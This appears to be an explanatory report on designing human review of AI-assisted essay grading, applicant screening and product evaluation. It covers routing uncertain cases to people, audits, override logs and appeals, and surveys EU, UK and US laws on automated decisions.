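The size of the permitted gap determines the workload. Take the teacher and tool from the earlier example, whose errors have standard deviations of 10 and 8 marks and a correlation of 0.3. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 35% of essays will have a gap of more than 10 marks, 16% a gap of more than 15, and 6% a gap of more than 20. For 1,000 essays, that means about 350, 160 or 60 third readings. The school should correct the tool's severity first. If the tool grades every essay 6 marks too low, the share with a gap of more than 10 rises from 35% to 42%, and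 adding 6 marks to each of the tool's grades would avoid those extra readings.

Double marking cannot reveal a mistake that both markers make, such as overrating a long essay with an impressive vocabulary.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

The methods so far require a person to judge every case. An organisation that can let the AI decide some cases alone has to choose which ones. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a method for yes/no questions, tested on fact-checking.

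The method starts with an AI that gives a calibrated probability, meaning that about 80% of the statements it rates 80% likely to be true are true. The researchers show people this probability, x, and measure how often those people then classify statements correctly, which they call V(x). Anyone who followed the AI would be right with a probability of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide where that figure exceeds V(x), and a person should decide elsewhere.

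The shape of V(x) also determines how much to tell the person. Suppose half the statements have a probability of 0.4 and half have 0.6. The organisation could show the exact figure for each statement or show 0.5 for all of them. If V is convex (its graph curves upward or is straight), the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6) is at least as high as V(0.5), so showing the exact figures is at least as good as blurring them. But if a confident figure makes people stop checking, the graph can curve downward, and blurring or hiding the probability may help.

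Agarwal and colleagues estimated V from about 45,000 judgments by 1,501 Americans, using probabilities from GPT-4o. When the AI's probability was 50%, no better than a guess, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment added useful information. But when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

The researchers then tested five policies on new participants. The table also shows the accuracy of the AI alone. The times are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided.

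| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, with one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

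Dividing the statements between the AI and people was the most accurate policy and took less than half as much human time as having people decide them all. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest made no detectable difference. An organisation that divides the work this way can therefore hide the AI's probability and keep its reviewers independent with almost no downside, at least on similar tasks.

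The participants lost accuracy mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. An earlier study found the opposite in radiologists, who judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little credit. Training evaluators to trust the tool more may therefore leave their overconfidence uncorrected.

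The researchers also calculated how accurate a fixed formula could be if it combined each participant's stated probability with the AI's. It was right 75.3% of the time, about the same as dividing the statements with a good routing rule, but routing took much less work.

A better AI leaves fewer cases for people to decide. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues reran the calculation with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and web search. They estimate that people should decide 13.9% of statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but that this would raise accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.7%. Having people decide every statement with the AI's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These predictions are based on how the earlier participants behaved, and no one has tested them on people using the new model.

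The method is harder to apply to essays and job applicants. Estimating V requires known right answers, and an employer doesn't know how the applicants it rejected would have performed. The calculation also gives every mistake the same weight. The participants were members of the public checking facts, so experienced teachers or recruiters might add more or less to the AI's judgment than they did.

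#### How much depends on the reviewer

An organisation without calibrated probabilities can use rougher signs of uncertainty, such as scores that vary between runs, disagreement between tools, or a mark close to the cut score. Suppose an AI tool marks 1,000 essays and gets 120 wrong. It flags 250 essays, including 80 of the 120 it marked wrongly.

| Review | Essays read | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
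| Flagged essays, fixing 90% of errors | 250 | 48 |
| Flagged essays, fixing 50% of errors | 250 | 80 |
| 250 random essays, fixing 90% of errors | 250 | 93 |
| All essays, fixing 50% of errors | 1,000 | 60 |

Reviewers leave fewer errors if they read a quarter of the essays carefully than if they read all of them carelessly. But 40 errors remain among the unflagged essays, however careful the reviewers are. Many of these will be mistakes the tool made with high confidence, and a second tool may well make the same ones. Reviewers would also add eight or nine errors if they wrongly changed the marks on 5% of the 170 flagged essays that the tool had marked correctly.

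Reviewers who see the tool's mark may be closer to the 50% rate than the 90% rate, as the Greek teachers were. The school could ask reviewers to mark the flagged essays without seeing the tool's marks. It could also mix in some unflagged essays, so that reviewers can't tell which ones were flagged as uncertain.

#### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

Many systems ask for a reason only when a person overrides the AI rating, so accepting it is quicker. Asking for a reason either way removes that incentive. The reason should refer to the work, for example "uses two sources but doesn't compare them", because a person can write "agree with AI" without reading it. This takes perhaps a minute per case, so a school with 1,000 essays might require reasons only for flagged essays and those near the pass mark. The argument is based on incentives and still needs to be tested in an experiment.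 Evaluators might also ask a chatbot to write the reasons for them.

### Checking decisions afterwards

#### Random audits

Only a random audit can estimate how many mistakes are in the unflagged cases. In the invented example, an examiner who re-marked 50 randomly chosen essays from the 750 unflagged ones, without seeing the tool's marks, would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one of the 40 errors. But the audit would give only a rough idea of the total. If she found three errors, the plausible total for all 750 essays would range from about 10 to 120.

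Kim provides a formula for how many human ratings are needed to estimate an average, such as a year group's true average mark. In the simplest version, the school averages all the AI's marks, then adds the average difference between human and AI marks in a random sample. Because the sample is random, the estimate is sound even if the tool is badly biased. The number of human ratings needed is

n = n\*(1 − R²) / (1 − R²n\*/N)

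Here n\* is the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without AI, N is the number of items the AI has rated, and R² is the square of the correlation between human ratings and those predicted from the AI's. If a school has 1,000 AI-marked essays and wants the precision of 200 human marks, it needs 70 human marks when R² is 0.7. If the correlation is 0.5, which is typical of the twelve models' results on the Brazilian essays, R² is 0.25 and the school needs 158. However many essays the AI marks, the number of human marks needed, n, cannot fall below n\*(1 − R²), which is 150 when R² is 0.25.

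A school can save more human ratings by concentrating them where the tool predicts them poorly. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, one with an R² of 0.8 and the other with 0.3. The plan that needs the fewest human ratings takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, and is as precise as 200 human ratings without AI. Compared with sampling both groups at the same rate, such plans save up to about 13% when the groups differ greatly, and barely 2% when they differ moderately. The school needs a pilot study to estimate R², and if the pilot overestimates it, the sample will be too small. The method corrects only the average, so a student whose essay the tool scored wrongly keeps the wrong mark unless her essay is in the sample.

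#### Override logs

A useful log records the evaluator's first rating, the AI rating, the final decision, the reason for it, and the model version. Every few months, someone who hasn't seen this information should re-rate a sample of cases where evaluators overrode the AI and a sample where they accepted its rating. If the overrides are usually closer to the new ratings than the AI ratings were, the evaluators are improving the results. The review needs to include accepted ratings because overrides alone don't show which errors the evaluators missed.

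Setting a target for overrides will make the override log unreliable, because evaluators can meet the target by changing marks at random. A better test is to insert a few essays with deliberately wrong AI marks and count how many the reviewers catch. The school should tell reviewers about this practice and must correct the marks before students see them. Such tests matter more as a tool improves and real mistakes become rarer.

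#### Appeals

An appeal should go to someone who has seen neither the AI rating nor the first decision. Otherwise, they may anchor on the disputed mark. But students won't appeal marks that are too generous. Suppose the reviewers in the invented example have left 80 errors, half of them too generous. If a quarter of the 40 students marked too harshly appeal, and the appeal marker corrects nine in ten of their marks, the process fixes nine of the 80 errors. Appeals help even less in hiring, because rejected applicants seldom know what rating they received, and the job may be gone before anyone rereads their application.

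#### Practice without AI

Several recruiters told Surati and colleagues that they had been losing skills since they began using generative AI, and the researchers consider the problem most severe among junior staff. These are self-reports, without tests of the recruiters' skills before and after. Still, someone who has never screened applicants unaided will find it hard to tell when a tool is wrong. An employer could have each recruiter screen one vacancy in ten without AI. This takes some time, but it gives the employer current evidence of how accurate the recruiters are on their own, which it needs to decide how much weight to give their ratings.

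### The reviewer who only takes the blame

Critics of human oversight argue that many reviewers can't prevent mistakes and are there mainly to answer for them. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call such people "liability sponges". They argue that effective oversight consists of knowing what a system can and can't do, seeing what it does, being able to control it, and stepping in before a failure does harm. They did their fieldwork on AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) in a biology laboratory, but a recruiter needs the same things. She needs to know how often the screening tool is wrong, see the applicants it rejected, be able to change its threshold, and step in before the rejection emails go out.

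Many reviewers lack at least one of these. A teacher with eight hours to check 250 flagged essays has less than two minutes for each. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed believed they had the final say, but many felt they had little choice about using AI because their managers demanded it, applicants were using it, and they needed to work faster. They reported only marginal gains in efficiency. A recruiter under that pressure would find it hard to slow the process down by disagreeing with the tool.

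Organisations could instead let the AI decide and spend money on audits and appeals rather than on a nominal reviewer. The fact-checking results give this some support, since the AI alone was slightly more accurate than people who had its help. But people improved the results when they received the cases the AI was unsure about. Passi and Singh think that AI agents will always need human oversight, and that the companies that build and deploy them must share responsibility for it. They recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene, with access to records and independent review when something goes wrong.

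Berger and colleagues' results suggest another answer. Ordinary review is weak because it depends on people recognising bad advice, whereas a confirmation tree only requires them to be reasonably good at the task itself. This answers the criticism about skill but not the one about resources, because a tie-breaker with 30 seconds per resume won't be much use either. An organisation can check whether its review works by counting how many planted errors its reviewers catch. If they catch few, it should give them more time or stop presenting their signatures as a safeguard.

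### Three sample workflows

#### Essays

Suppose a department has 1,000 essays to mark for a grade that counts. Its teachers agree on the rubric and choose benchmark essays before anyone runs the AI tool. They test the tool on 100 random essays from last year, adjust for any harshness or leniency in its marks, and record its version. A teacher then marks each new essay without seeing the tool's mark. If the two marks are within 15 points and on the same side of the pass mark, the department combines them using weights it set in advance. All other essays go to a second teacher, who sees neither mark. An examiner re-marks a random 50 of the essays that did not go to a second teacher, and any student who appeals gets a new marker.

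This takes longer than having one teacher mark every essay alone, but less than having two teachers mark each one. For weekly homework, the department could let the tool mark first, have teachers read only the flagged essays and a few random ones, and keep the marks out of students' final grades.

#### Applicants

An employer has 300 applicants and can interview 15. The hiring manager lists the requirements without AI. The tool checks each resume against each requirement and sorts the applicants into 60 who clearly qualify, 140 who clearly don't and 100 uncertain cases. A recruiter reads all 100 uncertain resumes and a random 20 from each of the other groups. These resumes are mixed together with no ratings attached, so she can't tell which group any of them came from. When she disagrees with the tool about a resume from either of the clear groups, the most experienced recruiter decides without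 seeing either opinion. If the random sample from a group reveals more than one or two mistakes, the recruiters read every resume in that group before the employer rejects anybody.

The recruiters choose the 15 from those who qualify, and the interviewers never see the AI rating. Rejected applicants can ask to have their application read again while the vacancy is still open. A year later, the employer compares the ratings with how its hires have performed.

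#### Products

The bicycle-light team has only three designs, so everyone can judge all of them. The team agrees on weights for brightness, battery life and cost, and each member scores the designs privately before anyone asks the AI. One member runs the AI several times in new chats, changing the order of the designs. The team has no record of the AI's accuracy, so the AI's scores don't count toward the total. If the AI's scores put a different design first, the members look for a specific reason, such as a complaint about battery life that they had overlooked, and check it. If the choice is still close, they show mock-ups of the two leading designs to 20 cyclists before paying for the prototype. After the launch, they compare sales and complaints with both sets of scores to start a record of the AI's accuracy.

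## What laws and examination rules require of the human decision-maker

An AI tool ranks 200 applicants for a recruiter. She can change any ranking, but she approves all 200 in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each. Some laws would treat her as the decision-maker, while others might treat the ranking itself as the decision. A few would apply in the same way no matter how carefully she had read the resumes.

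### When a person has to take part

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's introductory text gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

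Article 22 may still apply to the recruiter's decisions, even though it covers only those based "solely" on automated processing and she approved every ranking herself. European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

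The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it hadn't calculated it. An employer that buys rankings from a vendor creates much the same problem. If the recruiter approves all 200 rankings and seldom changes one in other weeks, an applicant has a good argument that the recruiter draws strongly on them. But the judgment concerned credit and did not set a percentage of approvals that meets this test, so a court would still have to decide how it applies to a shortlist.

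The UK had almost the same rule until February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by automated means alone if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits on using sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Ministers can define meaningful human involvement more closely through regulations.

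Under guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, reviewers should weigh the AI's recommendation, consider other relevant information and have real power to depart from the recommendation. Routinely applying the AI's output isn't enough. A reviewer who spent eighteen seconds on a decision would probably fail this test, unless the decision depended on one or two facts that she could check at a glance, such as whether the applicant holds a required licence.

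#### Examinations

Examination rules in England are stricter. Ofqual's position on AI as the sole marker implies that an exam board can't satisfy the regulator by offering human review only to students who complain. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the largest exam boards, applies a similar rule to coursework that teachers mark. A teacher may use an AI tool to help, but not as the sole marker. The teacher must review the whole piece of work, decide what mark it deserves regardless of the tool's result, and take responsibility for that mark.

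A teacher who approved 200 AI-generated coursework marks in an hour would break this rule, because nobody can review that much work so quickly. The writing assessment in which a head of department spent about 16 seconds per pupil would also break it if the assessment counted toward a qualification. These rules govern qualifications, so schools have more freedom with homework and mock exams.

Texas allows machines a much larger role. Since December 2023, an automated engine has scored written answers in STAAR, the state's school tests, and the state planned for people to rescore about a quarter of them. These include answers the engine scores with low confidence and answers it can't process normally, such as those containing slang or another language. The engine can therefore be the only scorer for most answers, similar to the routing method tested on fact-checking. Parents and school districts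 can also request a human rescore. When the system began, this cost $50, but the state waived the fee if the score went up.

### Which tools the EU treats as high-risk

Under the EU's AI Act, a tool's intended use matters more than whether a person signs the decision. Annex III lists uses that are normally high-risk, including judging students' learning and selecting job applicants. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which were open for public comment until July 2026, give examples of both.

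The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a case very close to the recruiter's, in which a tool compares resumes with job descriptions and produces scores or a list of top candidates. Recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement algorithmic recommendations", but the Commission still classes the tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. The classification wouldn't change if the recruiter spent ten minutes on each applicant.

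The table gives further examples from that page and from the European Commission's list for education.

| Use | High-risk | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | Proposes grades for tests or assignments that count toward a final evaluation | Calculates a weighted average of grades already given |
| Grading | Writes progress reports that a teacher uses when deciding final grades | Flags unusual patterns in a teacher's past grading for a person to investigate |
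| Hiring | Scores applicants' written or spoken answers to decide who gets an interview | Checks a professional licence against an official register |
| Hiring | Gives applicants a risk score from background checks | Schedules interviews |
| Hiring | Finds potential candidates online and produces a shortlist | Looks for bias in past decisions using anonymised data |

Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed AI system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the decision, and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in completed human decisions and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

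The exemption for preparatory work is narrower than it sounds because it excludes profiling. A tool that uses resumes to predict how well people will perform is profiling them, and its ranking also influences who gets hired, so calling the ranking "preparation" for the recruiter's decision does not make it exempt. Putting the resumes into a searchable database is legally much safer, and the Commission lists that as exempt.

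Schools have a legal reason to let teachers mark first. A tool that proposes a mark to be averaged with the teacher's influences the grade, so it is high-risk. The Commission's example of an exempt tool works only after the teacher has finished, flags departures from her usual grading and leaves a person to investigate them. A tool that scores every essay afterwards may not be exempt, because it may be profiling the students.

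#### The postponed start

The Act's oversight duties for high-risk grading and hiring tools do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the classification rules, the design requirements and the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the tools. The regulation's stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), businesses shouldn't count on another extension, because the new date does not depend on when the standards are ready.

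The Act will apply to a system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes, which may matter to many state schools. It is uncertain whether an update to a language model will count as a significant design change, even if it makes the tool much harsher or more lenient.

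Some parts of the Act already apply to schools and employers. Emotion recognition at work and in education has been unlawful since February 2025, with limited exceptions, so a tool that claims to read a student's or employee's feelings from their face is already a legal risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the 2026 amendments weakened the Act's AI literacy duty. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a particular level of knowledge.

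### What the person must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a high-risk tool to enable the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the tool. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

A recruiter can be aware of a bias without resisting it, so an on-screen warning might satisfy a narrow reading of this requirement even if the recruiter then approved all 200 rankings. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts this duty mainly on AI providers and so doesn't adequately address the working conditions that contribute to the bias. Even if a vendor adds an override button, the employer still decides how many applicants the recruiter has to process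 in an hour.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's own duties as deployer of an AI system. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

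A regulator could argue that an employer who expects 200 decisions an hour hasn't given the recruiter the necessary support. The employer could reply that the Act sets no minimum time and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Logs that include the time of each approval might resolve this dispute. DLA Piper, a law firm, recommends recording overrides and studying patterns of disagreement, which would also reveal a recruiter who never disagrees with the AI.

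The Act is stricter about some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Similar independent checks have worked well in experiments, but the Act does not extend this requirement to grading or hiring. One recruiter can therefore satisfy the hiring rules without forming her own view before she sees the AI's ranking.

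California's privacy regulations set a more specific test for automated decisions, and businesses already using such tools must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The recruiter may meet the first and third conditions, but she can hardly meet the second in 18 seconds if the resume runs to two pages. The employer would then have to treat the rankings as automated decisions, even though she approved them.

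### How American employment laws define the tool's role

No general federal law requires a person to make hiring decisions. New York City, Illinois, Colorado and California each have their own rules, which differ most in how large a part AI must play before they apply.

| Rule | Role of the AI that brings the rule into play | The recruiter's 200 approvals | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached another way | Covered if she relied wholly or mainly on the ranking | Enforced since July 2023 |
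| Illinois, amended Human Rights Act | Any use of AI in decisions such as recruitment and hiring | Covered | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado, 2024 act as passed | The output assists the decision and could alter its result | Covered | Postponed to June 2026 so that legislators could revise it |
| California, civil rights regulations | The system makes the decision or helps a person to make it | Covered | In force since October 2025 |
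| California, privacy regulations | The output replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Probably covered | Existing users must comply from January 2027 |

New York's definition is the easiest to avoid. An employer can say that it gives the ranking the same weight as work experience and education, which would put the tool outside the law unless the employer uses it to overrule a human conclusion. If the law does apply, the employer needs an independent bias audit from the past year and must publish a summary. But whether it applies depends partly on how much weight the recruiter gave the ranking, which is hard for the city or a rejected applicant to establish. Her 18 seconds per applicant would be useful evidence that she hadn't weighed the three factors equally.

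Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in employment decisions in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whatever part the AI played. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for these decisions. A separate Illinois law on video interviews requires employers to collect data on applicants' race and ethnicity and report it to the state, but only if they rely solely on AI analysis of the videos to choose people for an in-person interview. Adding a recruiter who approves every result might let an employer argue that it no longer relies solely on AI.

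The Colorado wording in the table is useful for comparison, but employers there need to check the current text because the legislature delayed the law to rework it. Under the 2024 version, an AI output only had to be capable of changing the result, so a ranking would meet that test even if the recruiter read every resume closely.

California's civil rights rules similarly cover tools that only help a person decide. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to these tools and require employers to keep related records for four years. The state's privacy rules define the tools they cover more narrowly. If a recruiter studied each resume properly, the employer could fall outside the privacy rules but would still be responsible for any discrimination in the results.

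#### Mobley v. Workday

Rejected applicants can also sue under older federal laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday itself, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions.

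In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for northern California dismissed part of the case but allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. He alleged that employers had handed their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others to the software. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that nobody had read the application.

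In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of a group. Applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's recommendation tools had turned down since September 2020 could ask to join. These rulings let the case continue but did not decide whether the tools discriminated.

If Mobley's theory succeeds, the recruiter's approvals may not protect the vendor. A court could consider whether the software was in practice rejecting applicants, much as the court in SCHUFA considered how strongly the recipient of a score relies on it. The employer could still be liable too, because an unjustified selection method that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended that effect.

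### What the person judged can demand

Under the GDPR, a person subject to a solely automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice held that this means an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that sending a complicated formula isn't enough. If the decision was allowed because of a contract or consent, the person can also ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The UK safeguards are similar and also require the organisation to provide information about the decision.

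These rights give employers a reason to exaggerate the recruiter's role. If she was meaningfully involved, the decision was not solely automated, and the applicant loses the special right to have a person intervene. An employer with a nominal reviewer may therefore owe applicants less than one that openly lets the AI decide, unless someone can show that the review was only a formality.

The European Commission's *Article 86* covers decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, whether or not a person took part. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, if a hiring tool ranked a rejected applicant 160th and a recruiter approved the ranking in a few seconds, an honest explanation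 would have to include both facts.

Article 86 gives a right to an explanation, but not to a new decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it exists alongside the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. That seems too pessimistic about hiring, where a recruiter usually takes some part in the decision and the GDPR right may not apply.

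The right to an explanation under Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. The 2026 amendments did not postpone the chapter containing that right, but they did postpone the rules on classifying and overseeing high-risk systems. Article 6, which makes grading and hiring tools high-risk, does not apply to them until December 2027. If an applicant relied on Article 86 before then, the employer would probably argue that its tool was not yet legally high-risk.

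From December 2027, deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system is used to make, or help make, decisions about them. Without this notice, few students or applicants would know to ask for an explanation. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

US laws on AI hiring tools mostly require employers to notify applicants. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using a covered tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Colorado's 2024 act went further, giving people who received an adverse decision a statement of reasons and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

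California's privacy rules will require notice before the technology is used and give people access to information about how it was used in their case. The rules will also let people opt out, with exceptions. An employer need not offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Another exception covers hiring tools that only assess whether applicants can do the job, provided that the tools work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate. Many applicants may therefore be able to find out about an AI ranking but not refuse it.

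### Why products meet fewer rules

The bicycle-light team can approve 200 AI scores for product designs in an hour without breaking any of these rules on human decision-makers. The GDPR protects people from certain decisions about them, and employment law protects workers and applicants, so neither covers the rejection of a design. The AI Act's high-risk category includes some products with AI safety components, but that part applies to AI built into the product, not to a chatbot used to choose between designs. If the light is unsafe, a high AI score is no defence under product-safety law.

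The rules can still apply to product evaluation when the "product" is a person's work. The Commission's draft examples treat an online platform that ranks self-employed service providers for consumers as high-risk, because the ranking affects who gets future work. A site that ranks carpenters could therefore be high-risk, unlike one that ranks cordless drills. An investor who asks AI to score a start-up's founders from their personal histories should also check the privacy rules, even if scoring the business plan alone would raise few questions.

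Consumer-protection law applies once a company shows ratings to customers. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake consumer reviews, including AI-generated reviews attributed to people who don't exist or who never used the product. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The UK has specifically banned fake reviews since April 2025 and requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fake ones. In the EU, a trader who says that reviews come from people who bought or used a product must take reasonable steps to check that they did.

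The bicycle-light company may therefore ask a language model to play 200 customers and use their ratings to choose a design, but it may not post those ratings on its website as the opinions of 200 cyclists. It could publish a score clearly labeled as coming from an AI, but general rules against misleading advertising would still apply, for instance if it asked ten chatbots and published only the highest score.
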